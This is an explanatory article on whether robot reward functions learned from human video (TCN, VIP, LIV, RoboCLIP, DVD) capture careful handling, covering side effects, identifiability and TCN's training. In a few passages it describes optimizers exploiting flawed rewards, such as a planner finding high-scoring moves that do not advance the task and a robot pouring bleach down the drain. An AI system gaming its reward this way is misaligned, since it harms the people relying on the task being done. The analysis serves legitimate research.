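# Robot reward functions learned from unlabeled human video, and whether they encode care

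## Background: learned rewards, and what it would mean for one to encode care

A reward function assigns a number to what a robot does, and training or planning software looks for behavior that makes the number as large as possible. Engineers have usually written reward functions by hand, one task at a time. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have instead learned them from videos of people pouring drinks, opening drawers and cooking. The best-known methods are time-contrastive networks (TCN), domain-agnostic video discriminators (DVD), value-implicit pretraining (VIP), its language version LIV, and RoboCLIP. All five produce a progress reward, a score for how far a task has advanced towards completion. If a robot finishes a job but breaks something on the way, its score may not be any lower, so a progress reward does not necessarily encode care.

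Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table and set it on a coaster, with a vase standing close to the straight path. One complete recorded attempt is called a rollout. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper on reward models for robots, describes two ways to use a reward function's scores. In training, the reward function scores many rollouts, and the training procedure adjusts the robot's control program towards those that scored well. In the other use, the control program stays fixed and proposes several candidate movements, and the robot carries out the one whose expected result scores highest. The word "optimizer" covers both procedures. Either kind of optimizer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones only by their scores, so if a rollout that topples the vase scores the same as one that spares it, the optimizer won't favor the second.

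### Why researchers stopped writing rewards by hand

Writing a reward for a household task is hard, even when the task is simple. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "often an art" and gives the example of lifting an object. The natural reward is the object's height above the ground. A simulator provides that height exactly, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate it from a camera image. Pouring is harder still. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) lists things an engineer would have to label in every frame, including whether the hand touches the container, how far the container tilts, how much liquid the target vessel holds, and how viscous the liquid is.

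Even a good hand-written reward can be narrow. The FrankaKitchen simulator, in which a robot arm manipulates common kitchen objects, comes with a hand-written reward. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) describes this reward as highly tuned. It is a weighted sum of four terms. Two are penalties for the distances of the object and the arm from their respective target positions, and two are bonuses, one for approaching the object and one for getting it nearly into place. No term concerns damage, so an arm that scraped a kettle along the stove would lose no reward as long as the kettle ended up in the right place. Judgments of the learned rewards should take into account that the hand-written reward they are meant to replace did not encode care either.

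An engineer could more simply give the robot one point for success and nothing otherwise, but a robot that starts with near-random movements hardly ever succeeds, so it gets few points to learn from. When Ma and colleagues tried a success-only reward in the simulated kitchen, the robot solved none of the tasks. A score that rises gradually as the task advances is appealing because the robot can learn from partial progress.

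Researchers learn robot rewards from videos of people because those videos already exist. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) point out in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* that collecting robot data at scale requires keeping the robot safe and the data good without a person constantly supervising and resetting the scene, while YouTube has many videos of people handling things in all sorts of rooms. In their November 2026 survey, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues still give the cost and narrow variety of robot recordings as the reason to use human video. They also note that human video contains no robot commands, and that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a movement requires. This second limitation matters for care because a firm grip and a crushing one can look much alike until the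 object breaks.

### From pictures to scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of color values, and two photographs of the same cup from different angles may have few of those values in common. All five methods therefore begin by passing images or video through a neural network that turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers (32 of them in TCN, 1,024 in VIP). The similarity of two embeddings can then be computed, for instance as the distance between two points. Training determines which differences between scenes produce large distances and which produce small ones. The embeddings of a table with an upright vase and the same table with the vase toppled may be far apart or very close together, depending on whether anything in training pushed the network to separate them.

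A user also has to tell the robot which task to do. One way is to provide a goal image, a picture of the finished scene, here with the cup on the coaster. The reward can then measure how much closer each step brings the camera's view to the goal image in the embedding, as in VIP. Other methods compare the robot's behavior with a video of a person doing the task, or with a sentence such as "put the cup on the coaster".

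### What "unlabeled" covers

Researchers often describe the training footage as unlabeled, meaning that nobody recorded the movements as commands, gave them rewards or marked which attempts succeeded. The video may still come with plenty of other information, and the methods differ in how much of it they use.

TCN and VIP come closest to learning from video alone, as both learn from the frames and their timing. For TCN, Sermanet and colleagues filmed each scene with two cameras at once, and the network learns from which frames were recorded at the same moment. But its early layers come from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and about 20 minutes of the footage for the pouring task shows robot arms instead of people.

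VIP learns from the order of frames in about 72,000 short clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. Ma and colleagues used the clips exactly as they had been prepared for an earlier system, R3M. *R3M* (2022) notes that each clip came with a written description. VIP ignores the descriptions, but it presumably still benefits from how the video was cut, because a clip that someone could describe in a sentence is likely to contain more purposeful movement than a random stretch of an hour-long recording.

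DVD needs a task category for every training video because it learns to tell whether two videos show the same task. Chen and colleagues also add a modest number of robot demonstrations. LIV needs captioned video, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe as "action-free videos with text annotations". They started from CLIP, an existing model trained to match pictures with text, and used about 90,000 video segments of people working in their kitchens, with about 20,000 distinct captions.

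RoboCLIP involves no reward training. Sontakke and colleagues took an existing model that had learned from HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos, and used its similarity scores unchanged. The text in that collection labels the videos only loosely. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (2019) describes how to learn from the narration without manual annotation. The method has to allow for speech that does not line up with the picture, as when someone says "now add the milk" well before or after the milk goes in.

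The supervision in these five methods ranges from timing alone to full sentences. A caption or category may happen to mention a spill, but none of the methods requires anyone to judge whether the people in the footage were careful.

### The broken vase, and three parts of care

The vase in the running example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the only reward is for moving the box, they wrote, the robot will probably knock the vase over. This can happen without any malfunction, because the reward doesn't depend on the state of the vase. A route that is slightly better for the box gets a higher reward, whatever it does to the vase.

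Amodei and colleagues argued that subtracting points for a broken vase is not enough, because the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and a designer may be unable to list every such disruption in advance. They called the general problem negative side effects. The idea was not wholly new, and they credited an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents", but their version caught on. They also sketched an experiment to test whether a program could learn to avoid obstacles without being told to, using a toy world with a simple goal and a new random arrangement of vases in every episode.

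*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) treated not breaking the vase as one of many implicit constraints on moving a box, along with not scratching the furniture and not bumping into people. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A robot also cannot avoid every side effect. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but may be unable to avoid running over ants if it works outdoors.

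In all these examples, a person wrote the objective and left something out. With rewards learned from video, nobody writes a list of terms, and people who carry cups past vases mostly don't knock the vases over. The hope is that the learned reward may capture some of their carefulness without anyone having to specify it. Making that hope precise requires a more exact idea of care than "don't break the vase".

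Care, as the word is used here, has three parts:

- **The condition of the object handled.** The coffee stays in the cup, and the cup does not chip when it meets the coaster.
- **Side effects on other things.** The vase is still standing, and the table is dry.
- **Manner**, which means speed, force, smoothness and distance from other objects. An arm that whips the cup past the vase with a finger's width to spare has been careless even if nothing happens.

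The third part, manner, differs from the other two because it leaves no trace in the final scene. A spill or a broken vase is usually still visible when the task ends, but after a near miss the scene looks exactly as it would after a slow, wide, steady pass. A reward computed only from the last frame could therefore in principle detect spills and breakage, but not manner.

### A test with two rollouts

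Researchers often check a progress reward by running it on videos of experts at work and measuring how well the scores follow the order of the frames. Tian and colleagues argue that this misses much of what matters, because the scores would still rise in the right order if a robot moved an object steadily towards its target but toppled a bowl on the way. They instead compare rollouts in pairs. People rate each rollout of a task from 0 to 100, and the reward model scores the same rollouts. The measure is the share of pairs that the model orders as the people did, which would be about half by chance.

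A narrower version of that comparison isolates care by using two rollouts that both finish the same task, one of which does damage. The reward encodes care if it reliably scores the clean rollout higher, by enough to change what the optimizer chooses. For manner, the worse rollout need not break anything, but it must run a clearly greater risk of doing so.

Both rollouts have to finish the task because a progress reward should give a low score to a robot that drops the cup halfway. That score would look like a response to the spill when it might only reflect that the cup never reached the coaster. "Reliably" means across many pairs, with the vase in different places and the camera at different angles, since a model with no sensitivity to damage would still rank about half of them correctly. The test only concerns rankings, so a reward could pass it without containing anything that resembles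 a concept of harm.

The last condition, "by enough", is the easiest to overlook. In general, the drop in reward for damage has to exceed whatever the careless route gains in progress. Suppose the straight path past the vase earns 10 points for quick progress, the detour around it earns 9.5, and the score drops by 0.2 if the vase falls (the numbers are invented). With everything else equal, this reward would rank the clean rollout first. But the straight path still scores 9.8 after the penalty, so the optimizer chooses it over the detour and the arm knocks over the vase.

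With embeddings, it is hard to predict how large that drop will be. *Yuheng* (2026), which presents a newer progress model, groups TCN, VIP, LIV and RoboCLIP among the early methods and notes that their distances often lack a calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes. The same drop in score may matter much more in one kitchen than in another. Most later systems build on large models trained on both images and text, and by July 2026 there was a survey of the subject, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026).

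A stronger optimizer can also exploit flaws in a reward that a weaker one would miss. Amodei and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. Their example is a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, which tracks cleaning well enough until the robot starts pouring bleach down the drain. Ma and colleagues saw something similar in the VIP experiments. When they let the planner search through more candidate movements, success with VIP's reward went up, but success with rewards from several other image models often went down, because the wider search found movements that scored well without advancing the task. In the same way, a reward may rank clean rollouts first among the handful that a weak planner proposes, but a stronger planner may then find a damaging rollout that scores higher.

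## What videos of people show about care, and what they leave out

A reward learned from video can reflect people's carefulness only if it is visible. People usually move differently when carrying a full cup than when carrying an empty one, and several experiments, many by a group in Genoa, have measured how well software can detect the difference.

### Care in the way people move

In *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (2021), Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to move four identical plastic glasses between shelves and a scale on a table. Two glasses were full to the brim with water and two had none. The researchers used coins and screws to adjust the weights so that each pair had a light glass (167 grams) and a heavy one (667 grams). A motion capture system tracked markers on each volunteer's hand and wrist, and a low-resolution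 camera on iCub, a humanoid robot, filmed the scene from across the table.

Instead of camera images, the classifier received quantities such as speed and curvature, computed from the apparent motion of the pixels, so it could not simply look for water. The researchers trained it on all but one of the volunteers, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each person. It separated full glasses from waterless ones with about 92% accuracy from motion capture and 91% from the robot's camera, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude one volunteer who moved slowly and carefully even with the waterless glasses. Including that person lowers them by only about a percentage point.

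For *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (2021), Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues then tested the method live with 11 new people, using only the robot's camera. With the same shelves as before, accuracy fell to 65%, and the classifier missed 62% of the careful movements. It did better, at 81%, when people carried the glasses along longer paths with columns in the way. But on short moves of about 40 centimeters without obstacles, it recognized only 2.5% of the careful movements.

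The classifier may have failed on short moves because people moved full and waterless glasses in much the same way. Lastrico and colleagues found no significant difference on these moves in how long the movements took or how the hand sped up and slowed down. They suggest that the volunteers may have taken no particular care over such an easy trip, or may have shown care in ways that hand speed does not capture, such as where they looked. Either explanation is a problem for reward learning, because a lot of household handling consists of short, easy moves, and a robot with a less steady hand may need to take care where people show none.

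Other studies support the finding that people slow down when there is something to spill. Ferreira Duarte, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2020), in *From human action understanding to robot action execution*, had six men hand over cups and found that they moved significantly more slowly when the cups were full. The paper also cites an experiment by Mayer and Krechetnikov in which people carrying coffee walked more slowly when concentrating on not spilling it. Lastrico, Ferreira Duarte and colleagues (2023), in *Expressing and Inferring Action Carefulness in Human-to-Robot Handovers*, asked 15 people to hand cups to a robot arm. A classifier labeled 79% of the full-cup handovers careful and 60% of the empty-cup handovers not careful. People slowed down even while reaching for a full cup.

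Robots can also signal care to people through how they move. Lastrico, Garello and colleagues (2022), in *Robots with Different Embodiments Can Express and Influence Carefulness in Object Manipulation*, programmed two robots to move objects either carefully or not. Observers recognized the difference, and it influenced how they then handled objects themselves.

So care is visible, at least when the task is hard enough to require it. But the classifiers learned from examples that researchers had labeled careful or not careful, and the video used to learn a progress reward has no such labels. The experiments also mostly tested care with the contents of a cup the person was holding. Avoiding a nearby vase is a different part of care, and the columns on the table were the closest these studies came to testing it.

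### What the training collections record

There is much more footage from outside the laboratory, and it is much less tidy. Ego4D, the source of VIP's clips, contains 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries, who wore cameras on their heads for one to ten hours each. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) describes the vast majority of it as unscripted. The wearers cooked, cleaned, did carpentry and went shopping, and annotators described what each wearer was doing in about 13 sentences per minute of video. EPIC-Kitchens, the source of LIV's footage, is also first-person and unscripted, but it has only about 100 hours, all filmed in kitchens.

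The people who made the instructional videos in HowTo100M, the dataset behind RoboCLIP, usually chose what to film and what to publish. A presenter who spills the sauce in a cooking video can film the step again, so viewers may never see the spill. Ego4D has less of this selection, but its camera wearers could review and redact their recordings, and some may have removed embarrassing accidents.

Reliable rates of spills and breakages are hard to find for these three collections. Searching the written descriptions for words like "break" would not provide them, because it would also return deliberate actions such as breaking eggs. The best general evidence is an observation in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2019) that people are usually competent, which biases video collections towards successful outcomes. Accidents presumably occur in thousands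 of hours of unscripted life, but they are probably a small part of it.

Something-Something is the exception. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) started with captions, whereas the usual procedure is to find videos and then label them. They paid workers to choose objects for a caption with gaps, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", act it out and upload a clip of a few seconds. The second version has 220,847 clips in 174 categories, according to Qualcomm's *something something v 2 dataset* page. DVD uses training videos from 15 of those categories.

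The official category list from Qualcomm, the chip company that now distributes the collection, includes many small mishaps. The table groups these categories by their names and leaves out throws and free falls.

| What happens | Categories | Examples | Clips | Share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills and overflows | 5 | "Spilling something onto something"; "Pouring something into something until it overflows" | 1,474 | 0.7% |
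| Topples, falls and collapses | 10 | "Pushing something so that it falls off the table"; "Poking a stack of something so the stack collapses" | 8,914 | 4.0% |
| Drops | 7 | "Dropping something onto something" | 9,900 | 4.5% |
| Breaking and tearing apart | 3 | "Bending something until it breaks"; "Tearing something into two pieces" | 3,880 | 1.8% |

These 25 categories account for about 11% of the clips, surely a far larger share than such events make up in an ordinary day. Some of the events are harmless, such as dropping a pen into a cup or tearing a sheet of paper. More importantly, almost none of the events are accidents. The workers spilled things because they were following the caption, so a puddle on the table means the worker did the job properly. A learner that treats every clip as a successful example of its category will treat the puddle as success too.

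The collection could still help with care, because Goyal and colleagues deliberately grouped similar actions with different outcomes so that a network could not rely on clues such as hand position. For example, 2,240 clips show people pushing an object off a table, and 1,321 show people pushing it so that it almost falls off. Other clips show people poking a stack that either collapses or stays up. These are close to the pairs of rollouts that a test of care needs, but the labels don't mark the collapse as the worse outcome.

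### Force and weight

Two Something-Something categories show how little a picture can reveal about force. In one, people try to bend an object that won't bend, and in the other they poke an object so lightly that it hardly moves. The object barely changes in either case, although the forces on it may be very different.

In the 2021 experiments by Lastrico and colleagues, the same methods that recognized carefulness about nine times in ten correctly distinguished light glasses from heavy ones only 54% of the time from the robot's camera and 62% from motion capture, even though the heavy glass weighed four times as much. The researchers caution that they tried only some of the possible features of movement. People watching others lift objects can estimate weight fairly well, so video does contain some information about weight, but the signal is weak.

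Besides video, Grauman and colleagues list sound for 2,535 hours of Ego4D, motion-sensor readings for 836 hours, three-dimensional scans of the surroundings for 491 hours and eye tracking for 45 hours, but no measurements of touch or force. Sound might help show care, because a cup set down hard makes more noise than one set down gently, but the five progress rewards use only pictures and text.

### Videos of things going wrong

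If ordinary footage lacks accidents, researchers can collect videos of them. The Oops! dataset by Epstein and colleagues contains more than 50 hours of video, in 20,338 clips from "fail" compilations on YouTube. In one clip, a person tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. Three workers marked when each labeled clip starts to go wrong, and they typically agreed to within about half a second.

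The researchers then tested whether networks could classify one-second windows as intentional, unintentional or the moment of transition. The best network, which had first learned to recognize actions from more than 600,000 labeled videos, was 64% accurate, against 33% for guessing. A network that had learned without labels, by predicting how fast a video was playing, reached 62%. This is encouraging for learning about manner, since a network must learn something about the normal pace of events to tell that a clip is running too fast. Using only the amount of motion in the picture gave 44%, so the better networks were not just reacting to sudden movement.

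Finding the moment of failure was harder. The best network placed it within one second in 76% of clips, compared with 88% for a person. Always guessing the middle of the clip would have scored 53%, because compilers tend to put the accident there. Predicting a failure 1.5 seconds ahead was harder still, at 60% accuracy when chance was 50%. This is the ability a robot would most need to slow down before hitting a vase. The networks also did badly when the task required knowledge of the world, such as that fire is hot.

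The network in *Memory-augmented Dense Predictive Coding for Video Representation Learning* (2020) learned from unlabeled video before training on the Oops! labels, and it classified the clips better than the earlier network with fully supervised pretraining. *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) separately labeled what people were trying to do and what happened instead. *Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) makes the most direct case for such data, proposing that a model needs to see failed attempts to learn the difference between an action and its goal. When everything in a video goes to plan, what the person did and what the person wanted look the same.

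None of this amounts to a way of detecting carelessness. A fail video has to show a visible failure, usually a funny one, so a compilation would leave out a near miss with a vase. Many of the clips show people falling over without damaging any object. *EgoOops* (2024) collects first-person videos of people making and correcting mistakes while following written instructions, but a mistake such as adding the wrong ingredient can happen without any spill or damage. The general-purpose models in those tests had limited ability to recognize when a person was correcting a mistake.

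### Two reward functions that the footage cannot separate

Suppose, then, that a reward learner has a large collection of videos of people carrying cups past vases, and that no vase ever breaks. Consider two candidate reward functions. Function A scores progress alone, while function B also subtracts 10 points for every broken vase:

- A(video) = progress
- B(video) = progress − 10 × (number of vases broken)

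The last term of B is zero for every video in the collection, so A and B give every video the same score. Comparing those scores with the footage therefore gives no reason to prefer one function over the other, and more footage of the same kind wouldn't help. A third function that *added* 10 points for each broken vase would fit just as well.

This is an identification problem because the videos are compatible with several reward functions, which differ on the cases that matter here, such as a broken vase. A trained network will still output a score for a broken vase, but that score will depend on how the network generalizes to an image unlike those it was trained on. The score might be low, for instance because a toppled vase could make the scene look less like the goal image, but the footage doesn't guarantee this.

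The argument is limited because the three functions differ only in how they treat an outcome that never occurs. It does not apply in the same way to how people move. If people regularly slow down near vases, a function that rewards slow movement there will score those videos differently from one that ignores speed. In the 360 handovers studied by Lastrico and colleagues, nobody dropped a cup or spilled water, so the recordings contain no direct evidence about how bad a spill would be. But people moved the full cups more slowly, presumably for a reason.

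### What a detour reveals

That reason supports a good reply to the identification argument. A person who takes the long way round a vase passes up a quicker route, and this choice is hard to explain under function A. A learner that considers both the route people took and the routes they could have taken can therefore get evidence about the penalty without seeing a vase break.

The earlier coffee example shows how this works. The straight path earned 10 points for progress and the detour 9.5. A common assumption in this field is that people choose better options more often but not always, with the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to its score. Under function A, a person would then take the detour about 38% of the time. Now suppose that the straight path carries a one-in-four chance of knocking over the vase. Under function B it is worth only 7.5 points on average, and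 a person would take the detour about 88% of the time. A single detour is thus 2.3 times as likely under B as under A. If five people independently take the detour, the ratio is about 70 to one in favor of B. (All of these numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for others.)

The reply is correct but incomplete. Algorithms that infer constraints from what people avoid build on the same idea, but the learner has to determine that the shorter route existed and that the person could have taken it, which may be hard with one moving camera. It also has to rule out other reasons for the detour, such as a chair just outside the picture.

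Even then, the size of the penalty is still uncertain. In the example, a penalty of 10 points with a one-in-four chance of an accident produces the same behavior as a penalty of 25 points with a one-in-ten chance. A clumsier robot has a higher chance of an accident than a person does, so the penalty and the chance have to be estimated separately. If nearly everyone takes the detour, the penalty must be at least fairly large, but there is no way to infer how large. And where people don't change their behavior at all, as seems to have happened on the 40-centimeter moves, the videos provide no information about the penalty.

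Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, has found similar limits. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Assuming that people choose better actions more often rules out that reward but leaves many others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward, except for a constant added to every score. For the vase, this would mean comparing the same person carrying the same cup across the same table with and without the vase on it, a comparison that everyday video contains only by chance. The Genoa experiments set up a similar comparison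 by controlling the contents of the glasses.

These results also depend on a correct model of how people choose. Someone who brushes past a vase may not mind breaking it, or may have misjudged the distance. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued that we cannot distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it by observing behavior alone, even if we favor simpler explanations. A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that do not come from the footage.

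Another way to respond to missing evidence is to keep track of the fact that it is missing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thinks about lava, because none of the development maps contain any. If the robot takes the written reward literally, it may drive through lava on a new map.

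Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A candidate for the true reward becomes more probable if the written reward produces behavior that scores well under that candidate on the maps the designer had in mind. Since those maps contain no lava, candidates that make lava harmless, wonderful or disastrous all remain plausible. The robot then plans cautiously across the whole set of candidates, so it goes around the lava. If it averaged the candidates instead, the wonderful and disastrous ones could cancel out, and it would drive through.

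A video collection without broken vases is like a set of maps without lava, so the sensible conclusion is that the penalty for breaking a vase is unknown, not zero. But a cautious robot may avoid anything unfamiliar, and much of a real kitchen is unfamiliar. The method also needs a set of candidate reward functions to plan with. A progress reward supplies only one, and nothing in its score for a scene with a broken vase indicates that the score is a guess.

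## Time-contrastive networks: following one demonstration frame by frame

TCN (2017) is the oldest of the five methods and follows a demonstration most literally. At each moment of a rollout, the reward measures how closely the embedding of the robot's camera image matches that of the demonstration frame at the same moment. A robot that follows a careful person this closely may pick up some of the person's care, even though nobody has labeled care as good. How much it picks up depends on which parts of the scene affect the embedding and on whether the robot's surroundings match the demonstrator's.

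### Training on three frames at a time

Sermanet and colleagues filmed people pouring with two synchronized smartphones. One showed the scene from the point of view of the person pouring, and the other moved freely around it. Training repeats the following steps many times:

1. Pick a frame from one camera, for instance one in which a bottle tilts over a cup. This frame is the anchor.
2. Pick the frame that the other camera recorded at the same instant, called the positive.
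3. Pick a frame from another time in the same video, called the negative.
4. Pass all three frames through the network, and adjust the network unless the anchor's embedding is clearly closer to the positive's than to the negative's.

"Clearly closer" has an exact meaning. If f(x) is the embedding of frame x and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between two embeddings, training aims for

‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

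The 0.2 is called the margin. Suppose the squared distance from the anchor is 0.1 to the positive and 0.25 to the negative. The left side is then 0.3, which is more than 0.25, so training adjusts the network to bring the anchor and positive closer together and push the negative away. If the squared distance to the negative were 0.5, the inequality would already hold and these three frames would not change the network.

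The anchor and the positive show the same moment from different cameras and may look completely different, while the anchor and a negative from a second later can be almost identical. To place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative, the network has to ignore the camera angle and encode what changes during the task, such as the tilt of the bottle.

A single-view variant needs only one camera, so it works with ordinary video. Its positive is a frame from just before or after the anchor, and its negative comes from further away in the same video. This variant does less to train the network to ignore the camera angle. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) included a version for comparison, with a window of one frame for positives and four for negatives.

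Because the negative comes from the same video, a vase that stands upright throughout looks the same in every frame and can't help the network tell one moment from another. Training therefore doesn't push the network to represent the vase. Sermanet and colleagues present this as a strength, since it lets the network ignore the background. If a vase falls partway through the video, however, its fall helps the network separate earlier frames from later ones.

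### The reward

Once training is over, the network stays fixed. It turns the demonstration into a sequence of embeddings v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, one for each frame, and does the same for the robot's rollout, giving w₁, w₂, w₃. The reward at time t is

R(t) = −α‖wₜ − vₜ‖² − β√(γ + ‖wₜ − vₜ‖²)

where α, β and γ are positive constants that the researchers choose. The reward is highest when the two embeddings coincide. The squared term makes large mismatches very costly, which helps early in learning, and the square-root term is there to keep small corrections worthwhile once the robot is nearly right. The formula compares frame 50 of the rollout only with frame 50 of the demonstration. A robot that does the right thing two seconds late therefore loses reward for being late.

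### Pouring beads and moving plates

To try this on a real robot, Sermanet and colleagues taught an arm to pour beads into a cup. The network learned from about an hour of footage, with roughly 20 minutes each of robot arms, people pouring, and people handling cups and bottles in other ways. They included clips of people tipping cups over and spilling beads because the robot might run into such events.

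The robot then got a single video demonstration of a person pouring liquid. It practiced for 10 iterations of 10 rollouts, or 100 attempts, and the researchers weighed the beads in the receiving cup after each attempt. The maximum was 189 grams. The robot spilled heavily in early attempts but poured successfully by the end. With a different demonstration, it needed 20 iterations. The robot did not learn to pour using rewards from the single-view variant, even though that network had been trained on the same footage.

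The weight of the beads in the cup measured success but played no part in the reward. It is also a poor measure of damage, because it doesn't distinguish spilled beads from beads that were never poured. Two rollouts that each put 150 grams in the cup would both score 150, even if the other 39 grams stayed in the original container in one and scattered across the table in the other.

The second task, done in simulation, was to move plates from one dish rack to another without dropping them. A person in virtual reality demonstrated the task by steering a free-floating gripper, while virtual cameras filmed from first-person and third-person views. The researchers also recorded random movements so that the training data would include more than good performances. A simulated seven-joint arm then learned to move the plates using the TCN reward.

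Dropping a plate should lower the reward here, because the plate would then be in the wrong place in every later frame, much as if the arm had never picked it up. But if the arm set a plate down hard enough to chip a real one, the simulated plate would still end up in the rack looking just as it does in the demonstration.

### How much of a spill reaches the embedding

The pouring footage included spills, which everyday video mostly lacks. Their presence doesn't by itself make the reward penalize spilling, because TCN training doesn't label events as good or bad. A spill lowers the reward only because the demonstration shows no spill at that moment, and only to the extent that the spill changes the embedding. If the demonstrator had spilled some of the liquid, the same reward would favor spilling.

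So it matters how strongly the embedding responds to spilled material. Sermanet and colleagues did not measure this directly, but they tested the embedding on five other properties of a pouring scene, using hand-labeled frames only for the test. For each test frame, they found the frame with the nearest embedding in another video and checked whether the labels matched. The table gives the share of mismatches for random guessing, for an ImageNet network without TCN training, and for the two-camera TCN trained with the inequality above.

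| Question about the frame | Random guess | ImageNet network | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hand touching the container? | 49.9% | 47.4% | 7.8% |
| Is the container within pouring distance? | 48.9% | 45.2% | 10.0% |
| Is liquid flowing? | 49.2% | 48.8% | 22.7% |
| Does the receiving cup hold liquid? | 48.4% | 49.2% | 31.5% |
| Which of four angles is the container at? | 74.5% | 71.8% | 34.8% |

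Compared with guessing, TCN training reduced errors on hand contact by about 84%, but errors on whether the cup held liquid by only about 35%. The test videos showed only clear cups, so opaque cups can't explain the difference. Shuffle and Learn, an older method that learns by judging whether frames are in the right order, did slightly better than TCN on liquid, with 28.0% errors, but much worse on hand contact, with 17.2%. Using two cameras seems to have helped a great deal with recognizing hand contact but not much with recognizing liquid.

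The training rule may be one reason. Hands move a lot during a pour and are easy to see. If the hand's position is enough to separate two frames by the margin, the inequality holds, and those frames don't train the network to track the liquid as well. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls this problem feature suppression. When several features would each work, a network may use the simpler ones and ignore the others. The training videos also included opaque cups, which often hid the liquid.

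*Learning Actionable Representations from Visual Observations* (Dwibedi, Tompson and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the TCN paper by several of the same authors, improved the network by embedding a short clip instead of a single image. With a 13-frame window, the errors on the two liquid questions were 10.2% and 18.5%, compared with 14.6% and 27.4% for the same design with one frame. (The two papers label the liquid columns in opposite orders, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which question.) The researchers still warned that the embedding can "fixate on some objects" and ignore others.

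These numbers are only indirect evidence about the robot experiment. The networks in the table were trained on a separate set of videos of people pouring liquid, about 11 minutes long, rather than on the hour of footage with the tipped cups and spilled beads. The embedding that guided the robot may have been more sensitive to spills. The five questions also didn't cover liquid on the tabletop. But detecting a small puddle is at least as hard as detecting liquid in a clear cup, and TCN was not good at that.

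### What the robot inherits from the demonstrator

TCN's reward more plausibly encodes the manner in which a task is done. It compares the robot's frames with the demonstrator's at matching times, so the robot is rewarded for roughly following the demonstrator's path and pace as well as for reaching the same result.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a person carries a full cup 60 centimeters in a straight line at a steady speed, sets it down after 6 seconds, and leaves it there until the video ends at 12 seconds. Suppose also that distance in the embedding is proportional to the distance between the person's cup and the robot's, and that the reward includes only the squared term, computed once per second.

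A robot that keeps pace with the person receives no penalty. A robot that moves twice as fast is 10, 20 and 30 centimeters ahead after one, two and three seconds, and the gap then closes as the person catches up. Its total penalty is 1,900. Both robots finish the task and leave the same final scene, but the slower one receives a much higher reward.

Experiments by Lastrico and colleagues showed that people slow down when handling full cups. *Property-Aware Robot Object Manipulation* (2021) proposes generating robot speed profiles that suit the object being held. When someone demonstrates with a full cup, the robot can copy their careful pace without representing the risk of a spill. Most later rewards learned from video don't follow the demonstrator's pace. VIP, for example, learns roughly how many frames remain until the goal, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction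 Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), while RoboCLIP compares whole videos and can capture some of a demonstrator's style.

Some experimental evidence suggests that timing carries over. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied another reward, TemporalOT, which also assumes that the robot and the demonstration are in sync. They found that it taught simulated robots to spend equal time at each stage of a task. One robot opened a door so slowly that it ran out of time. Huey and colleagues considered this a failure, which it was for that task, but it also shows that this kind of reward can control pace.

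*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) offers a similar hint about smoothness. Its reward tracks the handled object's position and orientation at every step of a demonstration. Tracking this full trajectory worked best, while target positions that jumped from one waypoint to the next made the robot move jerkily.

One weakness of TCN's copying of manner is that the reward penalizes every departure from the demonstrator's pace, even toward more care. In the example, a robot that carries the cup at half the person's speed also finishes within the 12 seconds, but its penalty is 3,650, almost twice that of the hasty robot. The reward therefore discourages extra caution even in a clumsier robot that needs it. Another weakness is that demonstrations of short, easy moves may show little caution for the robot to copy.

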